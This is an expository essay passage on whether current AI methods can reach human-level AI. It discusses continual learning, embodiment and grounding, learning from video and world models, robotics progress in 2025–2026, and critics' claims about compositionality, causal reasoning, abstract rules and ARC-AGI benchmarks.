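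Networks that train for a long time can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a much simpler model without hidden layers. *The Need for a Big World Simulator (2024)* divides the average error of a learner with limited capacity into two parts that closely resemble forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn.

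Companies also have a practical reason not to change released models. *In-Cell Learning (2026)* points out that safety reviews, test results and outside approvals apply to one exact set of parameters. Changing the parameters makes these reviews, results and approvals out of date, which may cost more than the computation needed to make the change.

### Learning without changing the parameters

The simplest reply to the critics is that models already learn quickly from their context, the text they can refer to while they work. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit in such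 experiments came from the translated sentences rather than the grammar explanations. Even so, a few hundred sentences is an amount of data that a person could learn from.

This makes the millionfold figure a poor guide to how fast a *trained* model can learn. Pretraining is slow, but it gives the model a faster way to learn. Patel noticed the same effect while writing essays with a model. Its first suggestions were bad, but they became good after several rewritten paragraphs. The improvement disappeared when the session ended.

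Longer contexts can postpone that loss. Gemini models have accepted a million tokens or more since 2024. If an employee hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, and each word counts as one token, a million tokens would hold about 60 eight-hour working days. An agent that works through code and records fills the context much sooner. The software then usually replaces the history with a summary, which may leave out important details. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement after such a summary, because the summary had left out the reason for making it.

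An agent can also keep notes between tasks. In 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which a model writes down useful strategies and consults them on later problems. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99%, because it wrote a short program that solved the puzzle and then reused it.

Notes worked so well here because a program can capture the whole skill. Notes capture little of how to play the saxophone, and most office work is somewhere in between. A new employee can learn a company's rules from a document, but not an editor's sense of which joke will work. How much this matters depends on how many jobs rely mainly on knowledge that documents can't convey, and nobody has measured that.

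### Updating the parameters after release

Where notes aren't enough, developers can retrain the model often. The coding tool Cursor does this with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Cursor reported in September 2025 that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor counts accepted suggestions as successes and uses them to train a new version through reinforcement learning. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next took about two hours. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

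This is learning on the job, and it uses only current methods. Javed agrees that it is continual learning but considers it very inefficient. It needs large batches of data from many users, partly because an update based on one example would damage what the model already knows. A user who wants to teach the model something personal has to compete with all the other users. User acceptance is also an unusually quick and clear signal, and few jobs provide such a signal hundreds of millions of times a day.

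Pooling experience across copies could make up for a model learning much less than a person from each day of work. If 100,000 copies each work for one day, together they gain 400 working years of experience. If the model learned a thousandth as much from each day as a person would, it would still learn as much daily as a person does in almost five months. Patel suggested in 2025 that a model able to combine what its copies learn in different jobs might quickly become a superintelligence without better algorithms. The actual gain would be smaller, because many of the copies' experiences will repeat one another, and companies may refuse to share what their copies learn. Pooling also helps least with knowledge that matters to only one employer.

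Researchers have made progress on smaller updates too. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a small model a large bank of memory slots, of which it uses only a few at a time. To teach it a new fact, they changed only the slots the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. In their 2025 experiments, they compared methods at the same amount of new learning. Training the whole model on new facts reduced its score on a separate test of general knowledge by 89%. A common method that trains a small set of added parameters reduced it by 71%, and their method reduced it by 11%.

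Adam Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL, a system that trains a model on notes it writes about a passage. SEAL rewards notes that help the model answer questions without seeing the passage. The model answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it was trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

The kind of training also affects how much a model forgets. In 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning damages old abilities less than imitation does, for the same gain on a new task. Reinforcement learning favors answers that the model was already fairly likely to give, so it changes the model less. Early in 2026, they applied this to learning from demonstrations. They gave a model a demonstration in its prompt and trained a copy without the demonstration to respond in the same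 way, which moves the lesson from the prompt into the copy's parameters. Their model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones.

No method yet lets AI learn in all the ways an employee does. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning (2026)* compares learning methods under several kinds of change. Methods that train a model on a teacher's outputs added knowledge reliably but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Compressing the context saved computation but did not make the model much better at learning new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use was best at updating knowledge, but unreliable rewards easily disrupted it. Human employees routinely replace old knowledge and cope with unreliable feedback.

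### Whether the solution would be a new method

Most of these techniques count as current methods by Christiano's test because the code for them already exists. In Genewein and colleagues' terms, they are evolutions of the present paradigm. The objection fails if longer contexts, notes and frequent retraining are enough.

Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning also does. Models are worse at judging their own work and gain less from each adjustment, but he sees both as differences of degree that are shrinking. He estimates that a person's brain performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. If a model could learn as much as a person from the same computation, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would give it over 3,000 lifetimes of learning. AI with human learning efficiency would therefore probably be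 well past human level, so AI may be able to reach human level with less efficient learning.

Sutton and Javed's solution to catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton calls "totally curable", is harder to classify. The system would learn a separate learning rate for each parameter, so that most parameters would barely change when a new example arrived. An algorithm called continual backprop would keep adding units with random connections to preserve the system's ability to learn. The code for continual backprop exists, which satisfies Christiano's test. But Javed says developers couldn't apply these algorithms to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. If he is right, it would be fair to say that today's language models lack something essential. Sutskever also believes that a better learning principle exists, but he won't describe it, so nobody can judge how new it is.

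Patel's forecasts have changed much more than this diagnosis. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That December, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected companies to release early versions of this ability within a year but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. In November 2026, Patel moved the date for superintelligence forward to 2030, but not because models had gained this ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models' weak learning makes them less productive, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't do a video editor's job.

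Patel now expects AI to automate AI research first and then find the missing learning methods itself. Progress on these methods would be fairly easy to measure, for example by how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. The forecast depends on AI research requiring less learning on the job than video editing does.

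## Whether AI needs a body

People always learn with a body, but language models have none. At the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, considered how much this matters. He proposed programming a simple "child machine" and educating it, rather than programming an adult mind. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped engineers could program something similar. They would test one child machine after another and keep the changes that improved learning, a process he expected to be faster than evolution.

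Turing didn't think a machine would need legs or eyes to be educated. He gave the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and whose teacher taught her by spelling words into her hand. He concluded that education only needs some way for teacher and pupil to communicate in both directions. He thought rewards and punishments carry too little information to teach the machine by themselves, so it would also need a language.

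Turing left open where to start and recommended trying two approaches. One was to begin with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. Language models fit neither plan exactly, since they learned English mostly from text.

People who say AI needs a body may mean that thought is impossible without one. They may mean only that seeing and acting provide training data that text can't replace. Or they may mean that much human work is physical, so AI that can't do it hasn't matched people. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

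### Whether thought requires a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when researchers were trying to write down everything a program needed to know as facts and rules. He thought the hard part was telling which facts mattered. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) gives the example of a gambler betting on a horse race, who usually considers the horse's age, its past results and the jockey. But sometimes the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, with the facts that normally matter in each. Dreyfus replied that a program would need a further description to recognise which situation it was in, another to recognise that one, and so on without end.

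Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they never start from meaningless facts. Someone in a stuffy classroom notices the windows as things to open and ignores the chalk dust because of their needs, body and past experience. To share this sense of what matters, a machine would need a model of a body "very much like ours", along with human desires, pains and culture. He thought there was no chance of building such a model.

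In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) argues that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge through physical sensors and express all its goals as physical actions. Such a system has little need for an internal description of its surroundings, because "the world is its own best model", always complete and up to date. His robot Allen had three layers of simple behaviour. The first kept it from hitting things by treating each sonar echo as a force pushing it away. The second made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. Dreyfus called this approach an important advance, but pointed out that such robots responded only to a few fixed features, as ants do, and did not learn, so they avoided the problem of relevance without solving it.

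In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a machine could mean anything to the machine. He compared a computer that handles only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters the person doesn't understand. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually succeed, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts, but Harnad thought nobody could learn a first language this way. He proposed connecting basic words to perception. A neural network would learn which visual features distinguish horses from other things, and "horse" would name that category. Once the machine could recognise horses and stripes, it could learn what a zebra is from a description alone.

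In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) applies the argument to ChatGPT, which he says lacks the direct connection to the senses that all verbal definitions ultimately depend on. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that language models get around the grounding problem instead of solving it, because they work with words that people have already connected to the world.

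Definitions of human-level AI concern only performance, so the grounding problem matters to a forecast only if it limits what models can do. Circumventing the problem may therefore be enough.

Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that thought does not require senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or even mental images, and sees nothing to stop it from proving that there are infinitely many primes. Some theories hold that concepts consist partly of sensory experience, or that thinking consists partly of processes in the body. Chalmers finds this plausible for some concepts, such as red, but not for all of them, and a single exception would refute the claim that all thought requires senses. Turing's example of Keller doesn't settle the matter, because she was not born deaf or blind and could still touch, taste and smell. Chalmers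 thinks that a person born without any senses would very likely never learn to think, but he attributes this to human biology.

A pure thinker would still miss a great deal. It couldn't fully understand "red" or "painful", or know how to ride a bicycle, and it might understand space only as mathematics. Language would make up for some of this. By reading about Barack Obama, the thinker could come to think about him, just as people think about politicians they know only from newspapers. It would learn the word "water" from people who have drunk water and swum in it, so language would connect it indirectly to the world.

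This argument concerns what is possible, so it can't show how much a real model learns about the physical world from text. Several experiments have tested that directly:

- **Colour.** In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' internal representations of colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two matched significantly, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.
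- **Direction.** In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick wrote out small grids as text and gave language models a few examples of what "left" and other words meant in them. The largest version of GPT-3 could then apply some direction words that were missing from its examples. Smaller models struggled.
- **Geography.** In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fitted a simple formula that converted the Llama 2 model's internal activity, as it read a place name, into a latitude and longitude. For places left out of the fitting, the formula produced a recognisable map of the world, but it did much worse within New York City.
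- **Physical state.** In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas trained models on descriptions of people pouring coloured liquids between beakers. From the models' internal activity, they could usually tell what a given beaker held. When they changed the activity to represent an empty beaker, the models' next sentences tended to change accordingly.

Models trained only on text can therefore learn a good deal about how the physical world is arranged. Training them on images as well seems to help surprisingly little with intellectual work. Chalmers notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without image training got nearly the same scores on standardised tests, such as law exams.

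Models have also learned much of what Dreyfus thought they couldn't. In 1960, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no imaginable program could interpret the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Today's language models get this right easily. People write about what matters to them, so models can learn much of it from text, even if Dreyfus is right that people's sense of what matters comes from their bodies.

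The mathematical results of 2026 are even stronger evidence that difficult intellectual work doesn't require a body. They are weaker evidence about whether it requires senses, because leading models now train on images too. Mathematics is also something a mind without a body should be good at. But a doctor who notices that a patient looks ill, or an engineer who hears that a machine sounds wrong, relies on knowledge that people rarely put into words.

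### Whether a body provides better data

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that text contains too little information to teach a machine how the world works. His best-known argument compares a language model's training text with what a child has seen by the age of four. In the version that Le (2025) records in *Model Distillation*, the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 58 million seconds. Each of its two optic nerves has a million fibres, and each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, which gives a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes. A large language model trains on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so LeCun concludes that the child has seen 50 times as much data.

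The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives a later version, in which the child has seen about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text on the internet. That figure requires each optic nerve fibre to carry just under one byte a second. Physiological estimates for the optic nerves are even lower, at about 1 to 10 million bits a second.

| Version | Text (bytes) | Four years of vision (bytes) | Vision divided by text |
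|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded by Le | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | about 60 |
| Reported by The Next Web | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | about 1 |
| The same text, with physiological estimates of vision | 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10¹² to 7 × 10¹³ | 0.07 to 0.7 |

LeCun's arithmetic is correct in both versions of his comparison, but the child's advantage depends on uncertain estimates and disappears in the later version. The comparison still suggests that children get far more data from sight than from words, since a child hears only tens of millions of words in four years.

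A more basic objection is that a byte of video usually contains much less useful information than a byte of text. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives millions of bytes and learns almost nothing new. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people process only about 10 bits a second in activities such as typing, speaking and playing video games. At that rate, a person would process about 70 million bytes in four years of waking life, roughly a millionth of LeCun's later figure.

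LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a network can learn by predicting one part of its data from another only if the parts are related. This is a good reason to think networks can learn from video, but it also means we can't use the number of bytes to predict how much they will learn. People born blind are just as intelligent as sighted people, though they never receive visual data.

Even if video is essential, a machine can get it without a body. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so about half an hour of uploads matches the amount a four-year-old has seen. A body also lets a learner act and see what happens. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around while an apparatus carried the other along a matching path, so they saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements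 by sight. However, the passive kittens caught up within days once they could move freely, which suggests that a learner that has watched a lot may need only a little experience of acting.

### World models trained on video

Predicting video is harder than predicting text because a model can give every possible next token a probability but can't list every possible next image. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and a network has to predict the brightness of a pixel that will be 1 if the ball goes left and 0 if it goes right. If training penalises the squared error, the best prediction is 0.5, so the network learns to draw a faint ball on both sides. Real scenes have many uncertain details like this, so the predictions become blurred.

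LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each part of a video into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the list for a missing part from the lists for the visible parts. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of individual leaves. Developers have to stop it from leaving out everything, because prediction would be easy but useless if it produced the same list for every video.

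In June 2025, LeCun's group at Meta tested this approach with a model called V-JEPA 2. It trained on over a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To make a robot arm complete a task, the researchers gave the model a picture of the desired result. It predicted the outcomes of many possible movements and chose the one whose predicted outcome was closest to the picture. In laboratories that weren't in the training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%.

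Other world models generate images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, creates scenes that a user can explore for several minutes. An agent can also train inside such a model. Danijar Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on recordings of the game Minecraft and let it practise only inside its own predictions. It then mined diamonds in the real game, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts.

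Realistic video doesn't prove that a model has learned physics. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulations of balls moving and colliding. The models predicted motion accurately at speeds within the range of the training data but failed outside it, and making them larger didn't solve the problem.

These results suggest that learning from video can reduce the robot data a machine needs. They don't show that learning from video makes AI better at law or mathematics, where models trained largely on text have made the most progress. World models are also neural networks trained by gradient descent, and their code already exists. If LeCun is right that text is not enough, language models may fall short of human-level AI, but methods that count as current by Christiano's test might still reach it.

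### Moravec's paradox

To do every kind of human work, AI has to move things as well as think. In 1988, Moravec observed that it was easier for computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers than to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and it still describes AI fairly well in 2026, when AI can solve a Millennium Prize problem but robots fold towels slowly.

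Brooks explained the difference by how long each ability took to evolve. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago. Humans have existed for about 2.5 million years and have been writing for less than 5,000. Brooks inferred that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once an animal can sense its surroundings and move around in them, because sensing and movement took most of evolutionary history to develop.

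He also considered the reply that symbols were the crucial invention, and that engineers could start with them and skip the slow early stages. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That was a reasonable argument about the robots of 1990, but language models have since started with words and become very capable without the earlier stages.

A shortage of data may explain the paradox better. People have written down their reasoning for thousands of years, but until recently almost nobody recorded exactly how their hands moved. If that is why robots have lagged, they should improve quickly as companies collect this data. The data should help much less if physical skill is hard for some deeper reason.

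### What robots learned to do in 2025 and 2026

Most of the new robots run on vision-language-action models. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *Helix*, which the robot maker Figure announced in February 2025, combines two networks. A large one interprets the scene and the instruction several times a second, and a small one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Helix could handle thousands of objects that were not in its training data. The design depends on knowledge from text and images carrying over to movement. Chalmers had already noted that language models needed surprisingly little extra training to control physical actions.

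The first Helix controlled only a robot's upper body. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the next version also walks and balances, and it unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without human help. In September 2026, Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 homes where it had collected no data. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 describes the robot tidying rooms, making beds and folding towels in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). When the robot failed to pick up an object, it tried again from another angle. It took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

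Figure also measured how much its new dataset helped. With the network design, training method, task-specific data and tests unchanged, pretraining on the dataset raised the success rate in unfamiliar settings from 9% to 56%. This is good evidence that a lack of data was a large part of the problem. But the robot still failed 44% of the time, which is too often for it to replace a cleaner.

Developers no longer need a robot to collect most of their data:

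- Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of recordings, using a method in which people carry handheld grippers. It then added a much smaller amount of data from real robots, including 7,200 hours recorded in homes. The error in the predicted movements fell steadily as the data and the model grew.
- NVIDIA trained a model called EgoScale on more than 20,000 hours of video filmed from people's own point of view. Its prediction error fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled, and models with lower error did better on real robots.
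- Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, found that its models learned from human video only after training on varied robot data. In one test, the robot data covered putting eggs into cartons, while only the human video showed how to sort them by colour. As the robot data became more varied, the model represented human and robot movements in increasingly similar ways.

NVIDIA's result is a scaling law of the form

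*L* = *a* − *b* × ln *D*

where *L* is the prediction error, *D* is the number of hours of video, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling of *D* lowers the error by *b* × 0.69. This can't continue forever, because the error would eventually fall below zero, so the law must break down at some point. It also doesn't say what error would correspond to human skill. Forecasts from the scaling laws for text have the same weakness.

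The amount of data is growing quickly. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that contributors upload 30 minutes of video every second. That is 43,200 hours a day, more than twice NVIDIA's entire dataset, although much of it may be repetitive. Figure plans to spend over $1 billion on data and computation in the next 12 months.

More data has also made robots more reliable. In *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, Li (2026) reports that the company Generalist raised its average success rate on several simple tasks from 64% to 99% with a model trained on over 500,000 hours of data. Even at 99%, a robot that performs 500 such tasks in a shift would fail about five times.

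Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its parameters. The robot uses the demonstration to choose among skills it already has, much as a language model uses examples in a prompt. It can't learn to grasp things from scratch this way. In another test, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. Given a dustpan instead, it used its other hand to push the blocks onto the dustpan and then tipped them into the bowl.

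Demonstrations can also convey things that are hard to put into words. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, Paxton (2026) points out that the instruction "put away the groceries" leaves out where the milk goes and which way the labels should face. Showing the robot once can supply such details.

These results make the data explanation of Moravec's paradox more convincing. However, the companies tested their robots on different tasks, so nobody can combine the results into a trend like METR's and extend it to the work of a plumber or a surgeon. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that by next year AI will control robots well enough to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. That would be a large improvement on five minutes for four towels, but such tasks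 are a small part of physical work.

### How slow progress in robotics would change the conclusion

Slow progress in robotics would delay the two milestones in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, because one covers every task and the other covers every occupation. Robots would have to do all of this work better and more cheaply than people, so difficulty with a single physical skill could delay the milestones for years after AI had surpassed people at intellectual work.

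OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", is harder to apply. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. AI that could do only these jobs would fall slightly short of "most" by wages and well short by number of jobs. It might still meet the definition if the intellectual parts of other jobs, such as a nurse's record-keeping, also count.

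The definitions of human-level AI from the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI Futures Project and Google DeepMind don't require physical work, so AI could meet them even if robots never improved. It is less clear whether AI could reach superintelligence in Google DeepMind's sense without better robots, because that definition covers virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues note that AI's means of interacting with the world will matter greatly. A system might design better experiments than any group of scientists and still depend on people to carry them out.

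Many forecasters don't seem to expect robotics to cause a long delay. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on forecasting platforms have moved from about 50 years away to about five, even for questions that require robotic abilities.

### Whether better thinking could produce better robots

The delay may be short, because AI could help solve robotics once it surpasses people at intellectual work. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil's opponent in the debate, expects AI to fully automate AI research, perhaps in 2027. He thinks weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will then "melt away" relatively quickly, which would directly help robots if data is their main problem. AI could also design better motors, hands and simulations. Erdil doubts that automating research would speed up progress as much as Kokotajlo expects.

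Robots have to practise in the real world, but this may not take long. At two minutes an attempt, 1,000 robots working continuously could make a million attempts at a household task in about 33 hours. Learning to care for a patient or repair an old building would take longer, because the results appear slowly and mistakes can do serious harm.

Building enough robots to do the world's physical work would take much longer than teaching them. If factories made 100,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year, making 100 million would take about ten years. This affects when robots replace workers, but the survey's definitions depend only on whether machines could do the work. A small number of sufficiently capable robots would meet those definitions, provided they were cheaper than people.

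AI can also affect physical work before robots are available. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that AI could first direct human workers, for example by telling a technician through a headset which part to replace. Those workers could then build the factories that make robots.

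## Claims that neural networks lack a necessary ability

A body is only one of the things that critics have thought current methods lack. Their objections usually have the same form:

1. Human-level AI needs a certain ability.
2. Current methods cannot produce that ability.
3. Therefore, current methods cannot produce human-level AI.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The first premise, that human-level AI needs the ability, is false if AI can do the same work in another way. The second premise, that neural networks can't acquire the ability, is hard to establish because a failed test shows only that current networks lack it.

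*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts claims that neural networks lack some ability according to what they would mean in the theory of computation. Some imply that no computer could do the task, or that any computer would take impossibly long to do it. But a surprisingly large number mean that a network can't *learn* the ability from a feasible amount of data. Large networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the dispute is mostly about whether training will find the right one.

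In 2019, AI Impacts catalogued the objections and divided them into two groups. "Inside view" objections concern how current methods work. Two are general claims that intelligence needs innate knowledge and that training needs too much data. The rest concern six missing abilities: causal models, compositionality, symbolic rules, hierarchical structure, transfer between tasks, and common sense. "Outside view" objections compare AI with other fields and with its own past. The list predates GPT-3, so later results are a fair test of it.

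### Combining familiar parts in new ways

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that this is because thoughts, like sentences, are built from reusable parts, a property called compositionality. An engineer could wire a neural network to represent one of these thoughts and not the other, so saying that the mind is a neural network doesn't explain why people can always think both. They said that a network that did have reusable parts would only be another way of running a symbolic program. This distinction matters for psychology, but a forecaster only needs to know whether training can produce such a network.

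In 2017, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks can understand new combinations of familiar words. They used SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands such as "walk left twice", each paired with the correct sequence of actions. Networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got over 99% of the rest right. In a harder version, the training data included "jump" only by itself, along with many combinations of other verbs. The best result on commands such as "jump twice" was then about 1% correct. A person who knows what "walk twice" means can understand "jump twice" after learning "jump" by itself.

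In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples and had it break each command into simpler ones. It got at least 99% right on every version of SCAN, including one that required longer sequences than the examples contained. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on many small tasks in which word meanings changed from task to task, so memorising them didn't help. It also passed the "jump" test, but still failed on longer sequences.

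These results answer the original objection, but critics have since restated it for problems with many more steps. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, though its training data surely included instructions for doing so. A model that can run a program doesn't have this problem, and current methods include such tools. The restated objection still matters for long tasks that no program can do or check.

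### Causes and interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that learning from observations alone can't answer questions about what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose air pressure is low on 20% of days, a barometer always shows this correctly, and storms occur on 80% of low-pressure days and never otherwise. Then:

- *P*(storm | needle is low) = 0.80
- *P*(storm | someone forces the needle low) = 0.16

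The second figure is the overall frequency of storms, because moving the needle doesn't affect the weather. But in a world where the needle caused storms, the daily records could look the same and the second figure would be 0.80. No algorithm can determine which world it is in from these records alone, however many there are. It also needs either an assumption about the causes or an experiment. Pearl places a third kind of question above these, such as whether a particular storm would still have come if the needle had been high.

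Pearl's mathematics is correct, but it doesn't describe how developers train language models. The models learn from text that includes reports of experiments and explanations of what causes what, as Pearl acknowledged in a 2023 interview. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed the same year that a network trained only to imitate an expert's experiments could then run its own to discover new causal relationships. Reinforcement learning also lets a system act and observe the results.

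Early language models answered some kinds of causal questions much better than others. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could tell in 97% of cases which of two named quantities causes the other, but it may have been recalling facts, such as that altitude affects temperature. When Zhijing Jin and colleagues removed the familiar content and asked models what followed from a list of correlations, the models did little better than guessing.

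Lake and colleagues set a more practical challenge in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). They wanted machines to build causal models instead of just recognising patterns, and to learn with as little training data as people need. In the video game Frostbite, one of their examples, DeepMind's DQN system played for 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two. A person could also switch to a new goal at once, such as finishing with the lowest possible score.

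The closest current test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, whose rules and goal a player has to discover by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and used them to plan. This largely answers the Frostbite challenge, though GPT-6 Astra had far more prior training than any human player. The result doesn't show that AI can work out causes in medicine or economics, where hidden factors affect outcomes and experiments may be impossible.

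### Abstract rules and innate knowledge

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn statistical patterns while people learn rules. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old babies two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". The babies could then tell that pattern from another, such as "wo fe fe", even when every syllable in the test was new.

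Marcus also described a network trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which end in 0. It has a separate output for each digit, and gradient descent pushes the last output towards 0 because that is always the correct answer in training. Given 1111, the network answers 1110, whereas a person would realise that the rule is to copy the number.

This criticism was sound for that design, but transformers use the same parameters at every position in a text, so what they learn at one position can apply at another. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that small transformers learn a general copying rule. Part of the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next, even in a random sequence. Gradient descent can therefore produce something that works like a rule with variables.

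Marcus's preferred solution is a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic programs. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) gives this idea some support. Its purely symbolic system solved 13.33% of one set of ARC puzzles, taking about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53%. Marcus argued in 2025 that language models that write and run code are also hybrids, and that their success vindicates him. He may be right about the value of symbols, but developers built those systems with current methods, so his point no longer counts against the claim that current methods could be enough.

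One objection is that people have innate knowledge that machines can't feasibly learn and engineers can't feasibly write down. Babies, for instance, expect an object to still exist when it passes behind a screen. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested a network that had learned only by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos. Its prediction error rose when objects vanished or changed shape impossibly. Even a version trained on one week of video did better than chance at detecting such events.

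These results show that a machine can learn some of this knowledge, but not that babies learn it. However, *The New Associationism* (2026) notes that even psychologists who emphasise innate knowledge put learning at the centre of children's development. The remaining objection is mostly about how much data neural networks need to learn.

### Adapting to new problems

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that high scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can get them by using enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill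 every enclosed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

ARC Prize has released two harder versions since then. The later figures below come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Test | Released | Early score | Later score |
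|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (best contest entry, 2020) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (best contest entry, November 2025) | 91.25% (best contest entry, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% (best model at release) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, standard set-up, December 2026) |

The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people new to the game. To score 100%, it must finish every level at least as efficiently as they do.

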